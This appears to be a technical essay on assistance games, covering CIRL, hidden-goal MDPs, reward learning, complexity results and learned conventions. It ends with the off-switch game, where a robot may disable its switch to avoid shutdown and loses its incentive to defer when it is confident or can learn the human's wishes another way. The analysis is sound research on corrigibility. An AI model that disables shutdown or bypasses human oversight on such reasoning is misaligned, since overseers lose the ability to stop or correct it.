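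$$b'(\theta) \propto \begin{cases} b(\theta) & \text{if } \delta(\theta) = a_H, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The coordinator is a single agent with one reward who cannot observe $\theta$, so he faces a POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of $\theta$, so there are $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states. A kitchen with 100 states and 10 possible goals has 1,000. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that every policy pair in the game has a counterpart among the coordinator's policies that earns the same reward. Solving the POMDP therefore gives an optimal policy pair.

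The reduction adapts a general method for teams whose members have private information. In general, the hidden state must contain each member's whole history of observations, which grows with every step. In an assistance game, the human learns $\theta$ at the start and receives no private information after that, so the hidden state stays the same size however long the game lasts.

In the button game, the coordinator can choose from four rules for the human: press the colour she wants, press the other colour, always press red, or always press blue. Only the first two reveal $\theta$. The coordinator picks one of these two and also instructs the assistant, so the players can't follow different conventions.

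As a corollary, there is always an optimal policy pair that depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$, plus, in the human's case, $\theta$ itself. The human can work out the assistant's belief because she has seen everything it has seen. One probability distribution can therefore summarize a hundred rounds of cooking, and neither player has to remember the individual actions. But the distribution is correct only if the assistant knows which rule the human was following, since pressing red is evidence for red under one convention and for blue under the other.

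The coordinator's problem is also larger than the count of hidden states suggests, because he chooses among $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules. With three actions and ten goals, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible rules in every round, before he considers what the assistant should do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the reduced problem has a much larger set of actions and may still be very hard. The hidden state also stays small only if $\theta$ is the human's only private information. In the project that *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* looks back on, the human's beliefs about the world were hidden too, so the hidden information had far more dimensions than a few reward parameters.

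The coordinator is a very useful benchmark. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* scores algorithms for repeated games by how far their total reward falls below that of the best joint policies in hindsight, which is the score of a coordinator that knew in advance what would happen. But the coordinator does not justify leaving the human out of the model. The problem has only one agent because the coordinator chooses the policies of both the human and the robot, and in practice no one can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the solution might still help to train people to be better teachers.

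### Fixing the human's policy

Suppose instead that the assistant's designer knows how the human behaves, in the sense of having a policy $\pi_H$ that gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and every $\theta$. From the assistant's position she is now part of the environment, like a kettle that takes a while to boil. When the assistant takes action $a_R$, the chance that she does $a_H$ and the world moves to $s'$ is

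$$P(a_H, s' \mid s, \theta, a_R) = \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R).$$

Everything on the right-hand side is known except $\theta$, which never changes. The assistant therefore faces a POMDP with the same $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states as the coordinator, in which it observes the human's actions. Unlike the coordinator, the assistant chooses only its own actions.

This model is older than the assistance game. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call it a hidden-goal MDP in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, and an earlier conference paper of the same title had already described an "assistant POMDP" with the person's goal as the hidden state. The definition lists the states, the possible goals, each party's actions, the transition probabilities, the reward and the starting distributions. It also takes the human's policy as given, and that policy "need not be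 optimal in any sense". The two parties take turns, and the human's choice depends only on the current state and her goal.

If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which each transition combines its own action with the human's reply. A hidden-goal MDP is a collection of such MDPs, one for each goal, and the assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which.

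Fern and colleagues recognise that designers rarely know $\pi_H$, so their assistant estimates it. It starts from a prior that favours policies close to optimal and revises it while watching the person, so that it becomes useful before it has much data. They tested such assistants with human subjects in two simple computer games and a desktop task in which users searched directories for the folder to open or save a file in. In the desktop task, the assistant predicted the destination and offered shortcuts. The assistants substantially reduced users' effort in all three settings, and the one for the folder task compared favourably with an earlier hand-built solution. This is evidence that a one-agent model can do well in practice, but it is not very strong, because the researchers admit that simpler special-purpose programs could have handled these tasks.

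A fixed policy can still describe someone who reacts to the assistant. Fern and colleagues define a restricted version of their model in which the assistant offers a "helper action" before each of the person's moves. The person accepts the offer whenever it suits her goal, earning a bonus, and otherwise carries on as before. Her response to each offer is part of the given policy. One could also add the assistant's belief to the state, so that a person who teaches the assistant can be modeled as part of the environment too. The designer fixes how the person responds, and this stays the same whatever policy the assistant adopts.

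If $\pi_H$ is the expert policy, the assistant's belief update is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as in the office-supplies game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe IRL as state estimation for a best response. The update yields the constraints of the earliest IRL algorithms if the human is a perfect expert, and the Boltzmann formula if the human is a noisy one. Different IRL methods correspond to different guesses about $\pi_H$, all of which are variations on expert demonstration.

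Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is enough to determine the assistant's best response only when the assistant's actions cannot affect what it learns. If the assistant can ask a question or wait, its belief about the human's reward is an input to a planning problem that IRL doesn't address.

### When assistance and reward learning coincide

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, starts from that planning problem. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah credited the idea to Fern's group and the 2016 paper. He wanted to explain why he preferred such models to the alternative, which he described as a system with two modules, one that tries to find out what people want and another that tries to do it. In an assistance model, a single policy does both.

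To compare assistance with reward learning, Shah and colleagues fix the human's policy, so what they call an assistance problem is the fixed-human POMDP. They define reward learning broadly, letting the learner ask the human a number of questions, each chosen in light of earlier answers, before it must commit to a policy for the task. They prove that this is equivalent to an assistance problem with two restrictions. All the interaction must come first, in a separate phase, and during that phase the players may only communicate, not change the world.

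The proof consists mostly of relabelling. A reward-learning problem becomes an assistance problem when each question is treated as an assistant action, each answer is treated as a human action, and the task begins after the questions end. An assistance problem that satisfies the restrictions becomes a reward-learning problem when its communication phase is treated as the questions and its action phase as the policy. Each strategy for one problem corresponds to a strategy for the other with the same expected reward. Reward learning is therefore assistance with some options removed, so an assistant with the right model of the human and enough computing power never does worse than a reward learner. Whether it does better depends on whether the removed options would increase the expected reward.

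### What a single policy gains

In Shah and colleagues' leading example, an assistant has to bake a pie for someone who is away, without knowing her favourite filling. In a numerical version, she wants apple or cherry with equal probability, and the right pie is worth +10 and the wrong one −10. She will be back shortly and can then say which she wants, but standing idle for a period until she returns reduces the payoff by 1.

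Let $b$ be the assistant's probability for apple. Baking an apple pie at once is worth

$$10b - 10(1-b) = 20b - 10,$$

and baking a cherry pie at once is worth $10 - 20b$. At $b = 1/2$ both are worth 0, which is also what the assistant gets from acting on the mean reward. Waiting is worth $10 - 1 = 9$. It remains the better choice until the assistant is 95% sure of one filling, and beyond that point the answer is no longer worth the delay. If she mumbles, so that the assistant hears her correctly only 75% of the time, waiting is worth $20 \times 0.75 - 10 - 1 = 4$. Below 55% the assistant might as well guess.

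The difference between 0 and 9 usually illustrates why uncertainty about the reward should make an assistant patient. It doesn't yet favour assistance over reward learning, since a reward learner that may ask one question before it starts also gets 9. But both pies need the same crust, and suppose it takes exactly one period to make. A reward learner finishes learning before it acts, so it waits until she returns, asks about the filling and then starts on the crust. An assistant that plans for the whole task makes the crust while she is out and asks about the filling when she walks in, so it loses no time and earns 10.

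The same freedom lets the assistant ask only the questions that turn out to matter. Suppose it also doesn't know whether she wants spoilt fruit composted or thrown away. The right choice is worth +2 and the wrong one −2, and interrupting her reduces the total by 1. There is a 5% chance that any of the fruit is spoilt. Asking beforehand is worth $0.05 \times 2 - 1 = -0.9$, so a reward learner does best not to ask and to guess if it finds spoilt fruit, which is worth 0 on average. The assistant looks in the bowl first and asks only if it finds spoilt fruit, for an average gain of $0.05 \times (2-1) = 0.05$. The gain is tiny, but a household robot could have thousands of such questions, and a person who had to answer them all in advance would stop using it.

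An assistant can also learn from ordinary actions. In a two-phase problem, the human communicates only before the task begins, so a reward learner ignores her if she later comes home and reaches for the jar of cherries. An assistant treats this as evidence, using the same Bayesian update as IRL, and can change its plan. The folder assistant worked this way and never had to ask anything, since every click was evidence of where the user was going.

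All these gains come from merging learning with action, and none of them requires the human to be a player. In the pie problem, she only answers when asked. The assistant that earns 10 is a single agent solving a POMDP, with her replies built into the transition probabilities. Shah and colleagues therefore make a strong case against separate reward learning, but it doesn't support adding a second decision-maker. Someone could accept all of it and still regard the two-player game as a roundabout way of writing down Fern's model.

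Merging also has drawbacks. The designer must model everything the human might do while the assistant works, whereas reward learning requires only a model of how she answers questions. An engineer can also inspect a separate reward estimate before a machine acts on it, or reuse it for another task.

### Where the human's policy comes from

For any fixed human policy $\pi_H$, finding the assistant's best response is a one-agent problem. This reduction takes $\pi_H$ as an input and doesn't specify which policy to use, so it doesn't show that the second player is dispensable.

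In a variant of the pie example, the woman can't be reached at all, but she can leave a piece of fruit on the counter before she goes out, which subtracts 1 from the reward. On mornings when no assistant is around, the effort would be wasted, so she never does it. A designer who records a year of such mornings and fits $\pi_H$ to the record gets a model of a human who leaves no fruit out. With that model, the assistant can only guess, and it earns 0. This calculation is correct for the fitted $\pi_H$, but if she did leave out an apple or a cherry and the assistant acted on the hint, the pair would earn $10 - 1 = 9$.

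Both figures are optimal values of correctly solved POMDPs. Solving the first POMDP doesn't show that its $\pi_H$ is a bad policy for the pair, because the solver holds her policy fixed. In the game her policy can vary too, and comparing policy pairs shows that the two are 9 worse off than they need to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point against the hidden-goal MDP, arguing that a model that places the human in the environment leaves out her incentive to teach. A designer can write a teacher into the environment, as above, but must then decide in advance that she teaches and how she does it.

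The game's advantage has a limit. If the assistant ignores fruit on counters, its user has no reason to put any there, and if she never does, the assistant has no reason to look for it. They are stuck, like the pair in the button game that always presses and always fetches red. The theory ranks the signalling pair above the silent one, but it doesn't predict which of them a real household will become.

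Repeated fitting can get around this using only one-agent methods. Suppose she occasionally leaves fruit out by accident, usually the kind she likes. An assistant fitted to the record picks up the association and begins to act on it. She notices and starts doing it on purpose. The designer refits the model to her new behaviour, and the pair ends up at 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this sort of procedure, iterated best response, as an approximate way to solve their game. Each step is a fixed-human POMDP, but working out where the steps lead, or whether they settle down at all, requires analysing how the two policies respond to each other, which means analysing the two-player game.

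Experiments can partly show how much damage a wrong $\pi_H$ can do. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average payoffs, like slot machines. The human indicates an option, the assistant decides which one the human tries, and only the human sees the payoff. The experimenters trained one assistant with the correct model of how the human learns and another that assumed the human already knows the best option and occasionally makes mistakes. Across 100,000 simulated runs for each kind of learner, the first assistant helped all four kinds that were learning suboptimally. The second assistant, which ignored the human's learning, could leave the human worse off than having no assistant.

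Here too, the solution was a better model of the human policy within a one-agent problem. The simulated people learn from what the assistant does, but they don't choose their behaviour to influence it, so a sufficiently rich $\pi_H$ describes them completely. Many real users may be like this. For them the fixed-human model is right, and the two-player game adds little beyond a source of hypotheses. The game adds more when people adapt their behaviour to the machine, as experienced users of almost any software do.

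### How far one agent can go

In active IRL, a single-agent method, the learner picks the starting state of each new demonstration to reduce its uncertainty, which can lead it to ask odd questions. In the pie example, the learner is fifty-fifty about both the filling and the spoilt fruit, so an answer about either removes exactly one bit of uncertainty. A learner that counts bits rates the two questions equally, although the answer about the filling is worth 10 and the other is worth 0.1. Scoring each question by the reward it is expected to add fixes this. An active learner that does so and plans its whole series of questions is solving the first phase of Shah and colleagues' two-phase problem, but it still can't make the crust while it waits for an answer.

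The teacher can also choose the demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss earlier work by Cakmak and Lopes in which a teacher picks starting states to minimize an IRL learner's uncertainty. They interpret this as a greedy approximation to the human's side of an assistance game. The learner runs plain IRL whether it or the teacher chooses the demonstrations. However, a learner can choose well only if it recognizes the gaps in its own knowledge, while a teacher who knows $\theta$ can directly choose a case that the learner gets wrong.

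The broadest one-agent proposal concerns what counts as evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options $C$, which may be implicit. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into something the robot could do, a trajectory $\xi$ or a distribution over trajectories, because the reward $r$ applies only to those. The human is then Boltzmann-rational over the translated options:

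$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\!\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}.$$

| What the human does | What she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Compares two trajectories | The two on offer | The one she picks |
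| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The robot's path so far, then standing still |
| Says "avoid the rug" | The instructions the robot understands | A random trajectory that fits the instruction |
| Leaves a carpet untrodden | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have produced this state |

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug. Crossing is worth −2 to the owner if she minds and +1 if she doesn't, because the robot gets where it is going. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. With $\beta = 1$, she switches the robot off with probability 0.88 if she minds and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the robot starts with a 50% probability that she minds, it should raise that to 77% if she switches it off and lower it to 14% if she leaves it running. Leaving it running is also evidence, because she could have switched it off.

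Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is informative. Someone who hits the off switch has chosen not to nudge the robot or speak to it, and one can model this as an earlier choice among kinds of feedback, with its own rationality parameter. They also warn that the robot doesn't observe an implicit set of options and may get it wrong. If the owner of the rug was in another room, the robot can learn nothing from being left running, and the update to 14% is an error.

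This answers much of the 2016 paper's objection about coffee, since a single learner can treat the owner's explaining, correcting and stopping the robot as evidence. The grounding function even includes a small element of the two-player game. To interpret "avoid the rug", the robot assumes that the owner chose her words as if it would respond by following an arbitrary path consistent with them. The robot therefore attributes to her a prediction about its own behavior, which makes her more than the isolated expert of classical IRL.

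But the prediction always assumes a robot that takes her words literally, even after the real one has learned to read more into them. Like the Boltzmann model of a demonstrator, the formula also has no term for what the robot already believes. Jeon and colleagues aim to learn a reward function, so another module must decide when to act and when to wait for more feedback. One can attach their human model to Fern's POMDP, as *AssistanceZero* attaches a learned one to a much larger problem, and get an assistant that makes the crust, asks about the filling and understands a hand on the off switch. It could also interpret the apple on the counter if its designer had listed leaving fruit out as an option and specified what it means, but whether she ever leaves the apple there depends on how she expects the assistant to interpret it.

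## How hard assistance games are to solve and to learn

A planner has to work out the woman's policy and the assistant's together to decide whether she should leave an apple on the counter. The amount of computation this takes matters mainly for the practical sense of "needed", because a better pair of policies helps only people who can find it.

### One planner and two planners

MDPs are in the class P, which means that an algorithm can solve them in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. POMDPs with a limited number of steps are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. The known exact algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

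A Dec-POMDP has several cooperating agents who see different things, and the work of solving one grows even faster than for a POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000, that solving one is NEXP-complete even with two agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of these. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, whereas researchers only strongly suspect this for POMDPs. Any algorithm will most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a description of length 10, exponential time would be $2^{10}$ steps, about a thousand, and doubly exponential time would be $2^{1024}$ steps, a number with 309 digits.

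The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square grid, in which only certain tiles may touch. The environment picks two squares by coin tosses and shows one to each player, and each player then chooses a tile for that square. The players lose a point if their choices break a rule, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit. Neither player knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the game lasts about 40 steps, but a policy that never loses a point has to specify tiles for more than a million squares.

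*Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) explains that each agent has to reason about the information the others could hold as well as about the state. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) cites a proof that even approximate solutions are hard to find. According to *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023), finding the best team policy is NP-hard even for two agents who act only once, if they share no information.

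In an assistance game, only the human has private information. She never has to guess what the assistant might know, so the coordinator's hidden state stays small. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the coordinator's problem as exponentially easier than a general Dec-POMDP. The problem stays within PSPACE if the game has no more steps than states. A rule for ten goals is only a list of ten actions, so a program can try every rule in turn and reuse the same memory.

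Fern and Tadepalli proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that the one-agent alternative, a hidden-goal MDP in which the designer fixes the human's policy, is PSPACE-complete even when actions are deterministic. Letting the human choose her policy therefore does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

### Removing the human's decision rules

A program that needs little memory can still take far too long to run. With five human actions and ten goals, the coordinator has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ rules to choose from in every round, and an eleventh goal would raise that to almost 49 million. The coordinator treats each rule as a single action and so has to consider them all, even though most are useless, such as the rule that sends people to the coffee grinder only if they don't want coffee.

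Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues address this problem in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Exact POMDP solvers usually build conditional plans by working backwards from the last round. A plan $\sigma$ consists of an action $a_R$ for the assistant to take now and, for each action $a_H$ the human might take, a plan $v(a_H)$ to follow afterwards. The solver stores the value $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ of each plan in every hidden state.

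The new method relies on the human's having full information. She knows $\theta$ and sees the state, and if she also knows the assistant's plan, she can tell what each of her actions will lead to. Her best action is the one with the highest stored value, so the solver can simply look it up:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)\; \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s',\theta).$$

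The maximum replaces the search over rules and gives the same result, because once the assistant's plan is fixed, the best action for a tea drinker doesn't depend on what a coffee drinker would do. The solver can therefore handle each goal separately, comparing five actions for each of ten goals. That makes 50 comparisons for each plan and world state, instead of a search through the coordinator's 9.8 million rules.

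In the button game, the assistant has four plans: fetch the colour pressed, fetch the other colour, always fetch red, or always fetch blue. The coordinator would evaluate all 16 pairings of these plans with the human's four rules, while the modified update evaluates only the four plans. The first plan is worth 1 because the human presses the colour they want. The second is also worth 1 because the human presses the opposite colour. The other two are worth one half.

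Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal and that each backward step takes less time and memory by a factor of $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$. They timed both versions on a two-ingredient cooking task in which the assistant doesn't know the recipe.

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
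| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes and two ingredients, the modified solver was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. The human had three actions (either ingredient or nothing), so there were only 27 rules to remove, but the saving probably compounds from one step to the next. With three ingredients, the standard solver hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

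The modification also improved approximate solvers. After an hour on the game with five ingredients, one unmodified solver had found only a policy with a value of zero, while its modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients. The largest game that Malik and colleagues solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

These are still small tasks. In a second test, a rover and its operator collected rock samples on a five-by-five grid, each moving two steps at a turn, and the modified solver took up to two hours. The update removes the human's rules but not the assistant's plans, whose number grows quickly with the number of rounds. If both players have five actions and the solver prunes nothing, there are 5 plans for the last round, 15,625 for the last two and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for the last three. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* reduces this number by planning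 as if the assistant will know the goal after one step. The rest of the game is then an ordinary MDP, but the method is exact only under the conditions described earlier.

The modified update also made the game more realistic by allowing for human mistakes. The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. In the formula above, the solver can replace the maximum with an average over her actions, weighted by any model that derives her choices from the actions' values, such as the Boltzmann model. She then makes mistakes but still takes the assistant's future responses into account.

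### What IRL costs by comparison

IRL avoids most of this work because it assumes that the human ignores the assistant. The learner solves one MDP for each candidate $\theta$, plus one more for the mean reward if the assistant then acts without further feedback. A method that steps from one candidate to the next may have to solve perhaps ten thousand MDPs. That can be slow, but each one takes polynomial time to solve, and the total time grows only in proportion to the number of candidates tried.

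Planning over beliefs takes much more computation. A belief about ten goals is a list of ten probabilities. Even if the assistant tracked them only in steps of 0.1, it could hold 92,378 different beliefs in each state of the kitchen, and it would have to consider how every action might change its belief.

The computation rises steeply because the assistant learns while it acts, whether or not the human adapts to it. Even in the IRL baseline that Malik and colleagues used, with an expert human, the assistant has to solve a POMDP to respond to her. Once the solver for the game no longer searches over the human's decision rules, it chooses among $|A_R|$ actions in each round, as many as the solver for a fixed human. Someone who finds the game too computationally demanding therefore has a reason to use plain IRL, in which learning ends before acting begins, but little reason to prefer a single-agent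 POMDP.

Some special cases of the one-agent model require little computation. Fern and Tadepalli studied assistants whose offers the person can easily ignore. They proved that the performance gap between a simple short-sighted policy and an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of the initial distribution over goals. This bound is about 3.3 bits for ten equally likely goals, and it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

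### Two halves of one solution

A solver returns a pair of policies, and the designer can install only one of them. The modified update assumes that the human knows the assistant's plan but doesn't specify how she learns it. In the button game, a solver that breaks the tie at random may pick the plan in which red means blue.

The number of equally good conventions grows rapidly with the number of options. Ten buttons and ten colours allow 3,628,800 ways to give each colour its own button. If the human and the assistant each choose one of these at random, they will get the colour right one time in ten on average, no better than guessing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this coordination problem and left it to future work.

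The players could try to learn a convention from experience, but this is difficult because, as *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* notes, when one agent updates its policy, the best response of the others changes. If the woman switches buttons because the assistant keeps bringing the wrong colour, and the assistant changes its interpretation at the same time, they will still be mismatched.

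### Learning a convention by repetition

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues address this problem in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (ICML 2026). In their model, the players repeat the basic one-round game $T$ times and receive a reward between 0 and 1 each time.

Unlike in the 2016 game, the human's preference $\theta_t$ can change in every round $t$, and the assistant observes the reward, but only for the response it gave. Working out what she wanted last time is therefore of limited use, so the assistant has to learn what her actions mean.

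The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares the pair's total reward with a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_R;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_R^{t};\theta_t).$$

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63. In 1,000 rounds of the button game, the best pair earns 1,000, so the target is about 632. A pair that gets the colour right 600 times has a regret of about 32. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. Since this is slower than $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of the best possible reward.

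The method begins with the same simplification as the modified Bellman update. The human's best policy is easy to find for any set of responses by the assistant, so the algorithm only has to search over the responses. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, this reduces the search from $5^{15}$ policy pairs to $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sets of responses. But the number of sets still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, so the algorithm can't check them all in a larger game.

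The remaining problem is manageable because it has a form of diminishing returns called submodularity. One can think of the assistant's policy as a menu. Each item pairs one of the human's actions with the response it will get, and she picks the item that best suits her current preference. The more there is on the menu, the less another item can add. For example, adding an item worth 0.6 to her gains her 0.3 if the best item already there is worth 0.3, but nothing if the best is worth 0.8. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapted one of the existing efficient algorithms for choosing items under such conditions, which guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$ of the best value.

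No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly, and most theorists believe that it is smaller than NP. The proof uses games in which the human can only press buttons that have no effect of their own. Suppose that she has two buttons and six possible preferences, and that the assistant has three actions, which satisfy preferences 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 2 to 5. Two buttons can prompt at most two different actions, so the players need to choose the two actions that together satisfy the most preferences. If they start with the third action because it satisfies the most on its own, adding either of the others brings the total to only five. The first two actions together satisfy all six.

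With many buttons and actions, this is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having fewer buttons than preferences. If she had a button for each preference, the pair could satisfy them all. The result still limits the practical use of the theorems about optimal pairs, because the best pair always exists but in some games nobody can efficiently find it or even come close.

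### What the human has to do

In this algorithm, the assistant keeps a separate record for each human action of which responses have worked well, and it adapts quickly enough to keep up when the human changes her policy. It needs no prior over $\theta$ and no model of the human. The abstract of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* states that any no-regret algorithm is enough, but the theorem requires one that tracks a changing target well.

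The human has the harder task. She has to remember every preference she has had and know what every combination of actions would have been worth under each. She uses this information to run the coordinator's algorithm, which optimises over all pairs of actions and then applies a randomised rounding step to produce a policy for each player. She then follows her own policy.

The human's calculation ignores what the assistant has been doing. Even if it brings blue whenever she presses red, she should keep pressing red until it learns. The algorithm rarely changes her policy, to give the assistant time to learn it.

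The faster version requires even more of her. Before play starts, the two agree on a secret signal, which is a random string of her actions, and on a code for the assistant's possible policies. Whenever her algorithm switches policies, she plays the signal and then spells out the new policy in the code. With five actions each and a million rounds planned, each switch takes 23 rounds, during which her actions have nothing to do with what she wants. Regret then grows only at about $T^{1/2}$, the best rate possible.

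If each player has five actions, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first bound guarantees an average shortfall below 0.1 only after about four billion rounds, and the second after about 250,000. Both take too many rounds to be of much use to a household, but they are worst-case guarantees. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also say the bounds' dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so real learners could be much faster.

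They also assume that preferences don't depend on earlier play. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the history, then with three preferences and two human actions, it can make any pair of learners lose at least a sixth of a point per round indefinitely. A person who gets tired of whatever the assistant keeps bringing also breaks the assumption, though she isn't an adversary.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't discuss whether a person could carry out the human's algorithm. Nobody could run it in their head. People may well manage the consistency it requires, since they can stick to a convention and rarely change it, and an assistant of this kind will learn the best response to any policy they keep to. But the fixed-human model already offered that, and a person who always presses red will still get the right colour only half the time. Software could run the algorithm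 for her if she told it her preference in every round, but then she could tell the assistant directly.

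## Shutdown and hidden observations when each side knows something the other does not

An assistant that has estimated what a person wants still has to decide whether to let her overrule it. This question does not arise in two-phase reward learning, because the assistant stops learning before it acts. In a model where the person continues to act, her attempt to stop the assistant is further evidence about $\theta$ that the assistant has to weigh.

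### A robot with an off switch

Any machine with a goal seems to have a reason to resist shutdown because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces this problem to a single decision. A robot has a plan that is worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can carry out the plan at once without consulting her, perhaps by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

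Without her, the robot can get $\mathbb{E}[U]$ by acting or 0 by switching off. If it waits, a rational human lets the plan proceed only when $U$ is not negative, so waiting is worth the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that $U$ could have either sign.

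Suppose that $U$ is +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of $2.4 - 2 = 0.4$. Waiting has an expected value of 2.4, because the human blocks the plan when it is bad. The robot therefore gains 2 by leaving its switch alone, even if its designer adds no rule telling it to.

The result depends on why she presses the switch. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as a reason not to model the human as an ordinary part of the environment. But their calculation rules out only a human whose choice is independent of $U$. Waiting is also worth 2.4 in a one-agent model with a fixed human policy that lets good plans through and blocks bad ones. As in the pie example, the gain doesn't require her to be a second decision-maker.

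### Errors, confidence and the price of doubt

If she makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ regardless of the plan, waiting in this example is worth $2.4(1-\varepsilon) - 2\varepsilon = 2.4 - 4.4\varepsilon$. Waiting is better than acting as long as she errs less than about 45% of the time. The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
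|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 3.991 | 3.996 | 0.12% |

A robot that is certain of $U$ should wait for a human's decision only if the human never errs. This isn't always a defect. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

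For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_H'(U)\big] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi_H(U)$ is the probability that she lets a plan of value $U$ go ahead, $\pi_H'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that she overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is the robot's loss if the switch went off at random. The first term grows as her choices follow $U$ more closely and as the robot becomes less certain.

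A designer can make a robot more willing to wait by increasing $\sigma^2$, but too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time. A robot that gives the plan a 60% chance of being good will wait. If the true chance is 90%, it gets 2.78 by waiting instead of the 3.1 it would get by acting. The opposite mistake is worse in this example. A robot that puts the chance at 90% will act, and if the true chance is 60%, it gets 0.4 instead of the 1.52 it would get by waiting. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more as the number of possible actions grew. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the model so that chance draws $U$ first and shows it only to the human, describes the same tradeoff,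 since a robot that is too unsure of the human's wishes keeps asking and gets little done.

The argument also assumes that asking the human doesn't lower the robot's payoff and that the switch is the robot's only source of information. In the third row of the table, waiting gains at most 0.05, so the robot has no incentive to wait if the delay lowers its payoff by more than that. And if the robot could disable the switch, learn $U$ some other way and then decide, it would get the full 2.4, whereas waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time yields 1.96. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge this second limitation, which is serious because a capable assistant would have many ways of finding out what people want.

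### When the best assistant disobeys

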